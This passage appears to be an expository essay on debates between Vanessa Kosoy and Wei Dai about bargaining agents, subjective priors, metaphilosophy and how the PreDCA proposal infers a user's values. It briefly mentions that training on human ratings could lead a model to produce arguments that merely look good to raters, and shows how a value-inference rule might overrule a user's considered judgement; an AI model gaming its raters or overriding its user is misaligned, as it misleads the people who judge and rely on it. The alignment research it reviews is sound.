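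If an ideal theory X produced a unique outcome in every game, its outcome against itself would have to be symmetric. The two drivers might toss a shared coin to decide who swerves, for an average of 3 each. The rock would get 5 against X, more than X averages against itself. Kosoy concluded that the lack of a best choice is a feature of the problem, not a defect in her theory. She added that the same is true of a single learner, which does better in a given environment the more weight its prior gives that environment.

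Dai did not think the two cases were alike, because a rock is not a decision theory. His puzzle was about an agent that can consider changing how it makes decisions and seems to have a good reason not to. Losing to something that never deliberates does not discredit a theory, but it is more troubling if a deliberating agent examines the theory and reasonably rejects it.

In an addition to the same comment, Dai guessed that Kosoy might answer that the CDT agent could become a haggler with a different prior from the other two, and so keep defecting while they cooperated. Kosoy developed this into a model. She represented a CDT agent as a learner that, in the long run, could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another action. She represented self-modification as learning at two speeds, with a slow outer process choosing the algorithm that a fast inner process runs.

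In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent would choose to become a haggler that lowers its demands slowly enough to get a good share but quickly enough to reach a deal. In the three-agent game, at least one kind of haggler does no worse than CDT. With the payoffs above, that haggler would be the slow agent that gets 5.

So a CDT agent need not lose anything by converting, which answers Dai's question as he put it. But the convert still defects, and the other two still get 1.5 each. CDT doesn't beat haggling here, because haggling includes agents that act as the CDT agent did. The convert's advantage now comes from a prior that makes it more stubborn, rather than from a different decision theory.

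Kosoy pointed out that if every player can choose its algorithm in this way, the choice becomes a game of Chicken, where bargaining hard corresponds to driving straight and bargaining softly to swerving. She expected two identical hagglers to both choose softness, and two CDT agents to crash sometimes. She was not sure what would happen between a haggler and a CDT agent. This game is close to problem 2, the race to commit before one's rivals do.

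*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses a similar danger, that players acting through computer programs may each aim for a different efficient outcome and so reach none. It shows that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, if programs can renegotiate, players never lower their expected payoff by choosing programs that guarantee them at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Chicken example that payoff is 1, so the guarantee would prevent the crash but would not determine who gets the 5.

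### Is a subjective prior good enough?

Dai found Kosoy's account of the three-agent game plausible, provided that the mathematics worked out, she could do something about monotonicity, and the problem of choosing a haggler's prior had a solution. He said that it would be "pretty unsatisfying from my perspective" if the solution was that the choice is subjective or arbitrary.

Kosoy replied that the prior clearly is subjective, but only within limits. She compared it to Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the length of its program. That length depends on which universal Turing machine, or general-purpose computer, runs the program, and no machine is uniquely correct. Dai had worried about this long before, asking in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether the free choice of machine means that complexity itself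 is subjective.

The choice makes only a bounded difference, however. If a translator of k bits lets one machine run the other's programs, no program needs to grow by more than k bits, and no weight needs to shrink by more than a factor of 2ᵏ. Kosoy expects the right answer to be a class of priors related in this way. Two priors μ and ν are equivalent if, for some constant C > 0,

μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ.

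*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) notes that the two standard ways of constructing a universal prior are equivalent in this sense and proves that they define the same class of priors.

For prediction, this is usually enough. If μ ≤ Cν, then for any data x,

−log₂ ν(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂ C.

The left side is the total penalty for predicting x with ν, measured in bits. With a ten-bit translator, C is 1,024, and ν's total penalty exceeds μ's by at most ten bits, no matter how much data arrives. The average excess per prediction therefore approaches zero as the sequence grows.

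A single haggler is in much the same position. The proof in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* bounds the loss from trying out false hypotheses by 3|H|N²R(1 − γ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, R is the largest difference between rewards, and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying |H| by 1,024 makes the bound 1,024 times larger, but the bound still approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1.

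Bargaining is different because the agents are in a race whose result can be permanent. Kosoy said that how fast an agent lowers its demands may depend on how many hypotheses it has to eliminate at each level. The agents in the post keep every hypothesis below some threshold of complexity. The number of programs up to a given length roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a ten-bit change in how an agent measures complexity could give it about 1,000 times as many ambitious hypotheses to eliminate. Its rivals might reach their lowest demands before it had noticeably lowered its own. In the three-agent game, that could decide whether it gets 3, 5 or 1, and later evidence would not reverse the outcome once the others had locked their strategies.

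Part of the theory still holds when a prior is replaced by one that is equivalent up to a constant factor C. The conjecture about games with a single efficient outcome requires the total prior weight on password hypotheses to stay above some positive number α. Under an equivalent prior, that weight stays above α/C, so the condition is still met. The choice among equivalent priors may therefore not affect whether agents can find an outcome that is best for all of them, but it may affect how they divide the gains when their interests conflict, which is the subject of Problem 4.

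Kosoy gave two further reasons to accept a subjective prior. The first, an evolutionary argument, was that agents with a given prior are likely to flourish in universes typical of that prior, and no prior is best in every universe. The second was that AI alignment does not need a uniquely correct prior, because an AI could learn its user's prior. The AI would need a starting prior to do this, which designers could base on an appealing measure of simplicity, such as the length of an expression in lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. She claimed that different reasonable measures would lead to similar results.

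This is a fairly good answer for someone designing an AI that serves one person, since the AI should presumably see the world as its user would on reflection. It is less helpful when several such AIs bargain with one another. If haggling works as Kosoy describes, an AI whose user has a stubborn prior may get more than one whose user is accommodating, regardless of whose prior is more accurate. The accommodating user might then prefer an AI that bargained from someone else's prior. The answer also doesn't help people choose their own priors, because they have no user to consult.

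Kosoy ended by asking whether there was any reason to think this picture was missing something. Dai did not reply in the thread. One possible answer is the effect of pace on bargaining, though Dai never made that argument.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* later described a way to keep the question open. An updateless agent could revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting one, and could adopt an "objective" prior if it came to think one existed. Whether this would satisfy Dai depends on what makes such reflection good or bad. He had stopped working on decision theory to study that question.

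## Metaphilosophy, and whether value learning survives philosophical mistakes

Dai wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, just as decision theory is about how agents ought to choose, whatever people actually do. His reason, given in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, is that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. His example was the number of professional philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. With a theory of ideal reasoning, designers could build an AI that improves on human philosophy, and people who found the theory convincing would have a reason to trust the AI's conclusions.

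In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai said that reaching a good long-run future seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy "so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it". He thought even that might not be enough, because people use moral views partly to compete for status, and they lose status by admitting that they do this.

A commenter on the 2023 post asked whether language models would be any worse at philosophy than at the many other things they had turned out to do well. Dai was not sure, but thought it very risky to count on them. A model might learn to do good philosophy from its training text, but its users still wouldn't know which philosophers to tell it to emulate. Later training on human ratings might replace that skill with an ability to produce arguments that look good to the raters. Philosophy might also be intrinsically hard for machine learning,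 and developers might discover this only after building the system, when nobody would want to tell the investors about the problem. Most of these worries arise because people have to judge the output and are poor at judging it.

In an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai argued that people could try to use philosophy to solve metaphilosophy, and that this has precedents. People once used philosophy to answer scientific questions one at a time, and then used it to work out scientific method. They did the same with logic and decision theory.

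Some commenters on the 2023 post thought this was the wrong direction. One argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. Another suggested that philosophers borrow rules of thumb from areas where mistakes show up quickly. For example, the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, came from real betting and became an argument about rational belief. On this view, philosophers make larger errors the further they move from the areas where a rule has been shown to work. Dai replied that this did not fit his experience, since he could not see which tested rules had led him towards UDT. If the second commenter was right, Dai has good reason to worry about philosophy, but metaphilosophy looks less promising as a remedy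 because it is even further from anything people can test.

Dai had also consulted people privately. One expected the first aligned AI to make it possible to upload human minds, which could then answer the philosophical questions. Another had an idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. Dai did not find this reassuring. He was still thinking about the subject in 2026, when he and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, maths and science.

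### A theory of agents instead

Kosoy replied to the 2023 post that a theory of agents is a more useful place to start. With such a theory, one could build models of agents reasoning about philosophical questions, and each model would answer a special case of metaphilosophy. She gave three examples:

- An agent might invent a theory of agents to improve its own thinking, which would be a case of learning how to learn.
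- Theorems might show that learning systems of many kinds tend to become agents of one particular kind, such as physicalist agents.
- An agent might learn to state its intuitive knowledge, including knowledge of its own values, in a formal language. Kosoy regards this as translation from an opaque internal language into one that others can read.

She was not sure that a general theory of metaphilosophy would ever exist apart from this, because "philosophy" may not be a natural category. In her view, it consists of whatever fields still lack agreed criteria of success, and people stop calling a field philosophy once it has them. Fields may lack criteria for different and partly accidental reasons, so they need not share a method.

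Kosoy accepted that anyone working on a theory of agents already relies on some view of what good philosophy is. She did not think the view had to be very rigorous, and pointed out that someone trying to solve metaphilosophy directly would face the same problem. By her own informal standard, an answer is good if it seems intuitive, logically consistent and parsimonious after enough reflection, which includes checking special cases and connecting the answer to empirical data. She also sketched a formal version, in which parsimony would become a prior that favours simple hypotheses, intuition would become the opaque reasoning at an agent's core, and consistency might become a learned method of testing hypotheses.

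Another commenter objected that intuition is "a large part of the problem", because intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers tend not to converge. In Newcomb's problem, for example, people who take both boxes can also say that their answer is intuitive, consistent and simple, and many have reflected on it for years. A different commenter thought such disputes might disappear on inspection, because taking both boxes may be the right answer to "which act is most useful here?", and taking one box the right answer to "what would the most useful general procedure choose?" Even if so, someone facing the boxes still has to decide which question to act on.

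Kosoy's informal standard seems good enough for her own purpose, since a few researchers can propose definitions, work through cases and correct each other over several years. Dai's request for a worked example, for instance, exposed errors in her first account of haggling. But Dai wants people to be able to trust philosophical arguments from an AI that reasons better than they do, and the standard gives them little help if their own intuitions are wrong. He named Kosoy among the commenters he still had to reply to.

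### The exchange of late 2025

Two years later, Dai criticised alignment researchers for being too confident about philosophy. He traced this confidence to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start the field. In Dai's account, researchers inherited from Yudkowsky the belief that metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, was already solved. They also inherited the belief that philosophical problems are not that hard and academic philosophers are just not very good at their jobs, so alignment researchers could solve the problems along the way. Dai admitted that he had benefited from this culture, which took his ideas seriously.

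Dai agreed that academic philosophy has faults, but thought the problems were hard. He argued that if humanity has few competent philosophers, that is a sign it isn't ready for advanced AI, and doesn't justify researchers acting on their own philosophical beliefs. He compared AI companies without professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell, at Anthropic. In another post, he said early AI safety researchers had made a clear mistake by not stressing that alignment's technical and philosophical problems might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development.

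Kosoy strongly disagreed. She thought academic philosophers had lacked the right tools rather than being exceptionally bad at their work, and that theoretical computer science, especially the theory of AI, now let people restate philosophical problems in a form they could solve. She also rejected the division into metaethics and decision theory. She argued that understanding an agent's values requires looking at what they do in its mind, and understanding its decisions requires knowing what they are for. Both also depend on the agent's beliefs and how it learns.

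Kosoy described two opposite errors in how confident researchers are. One is dismissing a thought experiment that is puzzling. The other is doubting endlessly, which prevents progress because every useful idea is half-intuitive at first and cannot yet answer every objection. The second description fits Dai's habitual distrust of new approaches fairly well, though she did not say she had him in mind.

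Other people replied to Kosoy, and one of them defended the old division with an example. Two AIs each know exactly what they want, but they must divide the resources of space between them, and each can threaten a war that would destroy both. They still need a theory of how to bargain. The example shows that some questions about decisions remain after the questions about values have been answered, but it doesn't refute Kosoy, whose theory is meant to cover bargaining too.

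A more hostile commenter thought that her restatements would remove whatever made people care about the problems, and that choosing a formalism would amount to redefining the problem to make the formalism's solution correct. The commenter also believed that no correct system of ethics exists, and saw the lack of agreement among reasonably rational humans as strong evidence that there is no single code every rational agent would accept.

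Kosoy replied by distinguishing a theory of human preferences from a metatheory of preferences. The theory would describe what people want, and she expects it to be complicated because humans are. The metatheory would define what it means for anything to have preferences and identify which things have them. She expects it to be fairly simple, just as the general laws of how continents form are simpler than the shape of Africa.

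This is a good answer to the objection that Kosoy is looking for one correct moral code, since a metatheory does not require one. It is a weaker answer to the objection that her approach is circular, because two simple metatheories might disagree about which of a person's habits are preferences and which are mistakes, and something other than simplicity would then have to decide between them. Kosoy has proposed a metatheory specific enough to test on this point.

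### How PreDCA infers values

PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Kosoy, who now calls it Physicalist Superimitation, has said that this kind of approach may make it easier to align a full superintelligence than to align an AI restricted to narrow tasks. The AI's goal is to help its user, but nobody tells it who the user is or what the user wants. It works both out in five steps:

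1. Using infra-Bayesian physicalism, it forms hypotheses about the whole world and about which programs are running there.
2. It looks for its precursors. A program is a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from existing by following a different policy.
3. Infinitely many programs could have produced a precursor's observed behaviour, so the AI models the precursor as whichever of them is most like an agent.
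4. It discards candidates that are unlikely to be the real user, such as remote aliens trying to gain influence over it.
5. It infers the values of the candidates that remain, combines them, and chooses the policy that best serves the result.

Steps 3 and 5 both depend on how well an agent serves a given utility function U. Imagine replacing the agent's policy with one drawn at random. If very few random policies would do as well by U, the agent is good at pursuing U. The AI then weighs each candidate U by

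Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U],

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Without this penalty for length, the AI could explain anything as an agent. A table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, but a utility function that demanded precisely that would take an enormous number of bits to write down.

Suppose a user tries to reduce suffering but ignores the suffering of fish because of a bad argument. Let "reduce suffering" take 10 bits to describe and "reduce suffering, except in fish" take 25. (Real values would need far more.) The user serves the first value better than all but 2^(−20) of random policies, or about one in a million. The user's behaviour fits the second value more closely, and only 2^(−30) of policies, about one in a billion, would do as well. The weights are

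2^(−10) / 2^(−20) = 2^10 = 1,024 and 2^(−25) / 2^(−30) = 2^5 = 32.

The odds favor the simpler value by 32 to 1, so the AI puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that the user cares about all suffering. It treats the neglect of fish as an error in how the user pursues that value.

### When a mistake looks like a value

The result changes if the user makes the mistake often enough. The exception for fish takes 15 extra bits to describe, so the value that includes it wins once it improves the fit by more than 15 bits. If only 2^(−45) of policies would score as well under this longer value, its weight rises to 2^20, which is 1,024 times the weight of the simpler one. The AI would then conclude that the user really does not care about fish.

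Repetition could easily produce such numbers. Suppose the two values start with the same fit, at 2^(−20), and each decision the user makes about fish halves the share of random policies that do as well as the user by the longer value. Even if the simpler value's fit stays the same, the two draw level after 15 decisions, and the longer value leads by 1,024 to 1 after 25. The rule will therefore tend to filter out occasional slips and keep consistent mistakes. Philosophical mistakes are often consistent, because someone who accepts a bad argument applies it every time the question comes up.

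The AI can also fail in the opposite way. Another user might have thought hard about fish and concluded, with good reason, that they do not suffer in a way that matters. If this user behaved exactly as the first one did, with the same 10 and 25 bits and the same fit, the AI would again favour the simpler value by 32 to 1. It would overrule a considered judgement because the formula has no term for whether the exception is a mistake.

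Kosoy could reply that a policy includes what someone would do on hearing a good objection, as well as what they have already done. If the first user would change their mind after an hour with a marine biologist and the second would not, their policies differ, and the rule could distinguish them if it gave such situations enough weight. But this only helps with mistakes that the user would correct, and Dai complains that people often cannot recognise good philosophy even when someone shows it to them.

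One commenter on the method worried about an even more extreme case. If all sequences of n yes-or-no actions are equally likely in the random draw, only one in 2^n matches what the user does. The value "act exactly as this brain would" takes B bits to describe, so its weight is 2^(n − B), which exceeds 1 once the user has taken more than B actions and keeps growing without limit. The AI would conclude that the user wanted to do exactly what they did, so nothing could count as a mistake.

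A draw that favours simple policies would avoid this. It would pick the user's own policy with a probability of roughly 2^(−B) or more, so dividing by that probability could raise the weight by a factor of about 2^B at most. The penalty for the policy's B bits of description would cancel that increase, and the weight would stay near 1, far below the 1,024 for "reduce suffering". What counts as a mistake therefore depends on both a prior over policies and a measure of simplicity.

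Mistakes about means should cause less trouble than mistakes about ends. If a user wants money and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the AI can infer that the user wants money and use its own decision theory to get it. Taking both boxes, Dai's favourite example of bad philosophy, might therefore do little harm. But a user who took both boxes on principle often enough might seem to value the principle for its own sake. If, as Kosoy thinks, nobody can cleanly separate values from decisions, such cases are hard to rule out.

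### A user who is unsure what is right

PreDCA defines the user as an agent at one moment before the AI exists. This stops the AI from changing the user into someone easier to please, since nothing it does can alter what the earlier user valued. The AI can still extrapolate how the earlier user would have behaved later. But if the real user later changes their mind about ethics, the AI's goal does not change.

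Dai's concern about moral uncertainty is general, and it is unclear whether he ever raised it with Kosoy about PreDCA in particular. In another comment, he said that the AI risk community had settled on aligning AI with human values or intent as the solution, and that few people had thought even a few steps beyond success. Applied to PreDCA, the concern is that the user may not yet know what they ought to value when the AI infers their values.

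Suppose the user gives 60% credence to the view that only people alive now matter and 40% to the view that future people matter equally. The AI can spend a large fund on people alive now, invest it for future people, or divide it. For simplicity, assume that both views can be scored on one scale, though many philosophers would dispute this.

| Use of the fund | If only present people matter | If future people matter equally | 60/40 average |
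|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Invest | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Divide | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the user has always hedged between the two views, the simplest utility function that fits may be the 60/40 average. The AI would then divide the fund, and would keep dividing it even if it later found a decisive argument for one of the views, because it would have treated the user's doubt as a fixed preference for compromise. An AI that could first discover which view was right would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8.

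The rule might instead pick out a value such as "do whatever I would endorse after careful reflection". A user who looked for arguments and put off irreversible choices would fit this value better than the average. The values of physicalist agents can depend on the outputs of computations, so the theory seems able to represent this value. The AI would then have a reason to work out the answer before spending the fund. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post similarly expected that any AI that did what its user intended would, if told to maximise ethical goodness, try to get better at philosophy and keep its options open in the meantime.

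This seems to be the best defence of PreDCA, but it depends on what "careful reflection" means for this user. The user might reach different conclusions after a year of reflecting alone than after a year of debating opponents, and their past behaviour may give almost no evidence of which conclusions they would trust. An AI that copies the user's present way of reasoning also copies any bad habits, and using a better way of reasoning requires somebody to explain what makes it better, which is the theory Dai wants.

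*A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* raises a related problem about the AI's own beliefs. It argues that anyone competent in philosophy today should be uncertain about the nature of values, and so cannot be sure that serving human values is right, since an AI should perhaps follow objective moral truths instead if they exist. The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. PreDCA appears to avoid the problem because the AI's goal is a mathematical definition that no conclusion about moral truth would change. The designers still face this uncertainty, however, when they choose the definition.

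Kosoy expects to use a detailed mathematical theory to establish that an AI is aligned. Researchers would check the theory's modelling assumptions with computational experiments and against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. The experiments could show that PreDCA recovers the values of simple artificial agents whose mistakes the experimenters had put in. But there is no agreed list of human users' mistakes to compare the results with.
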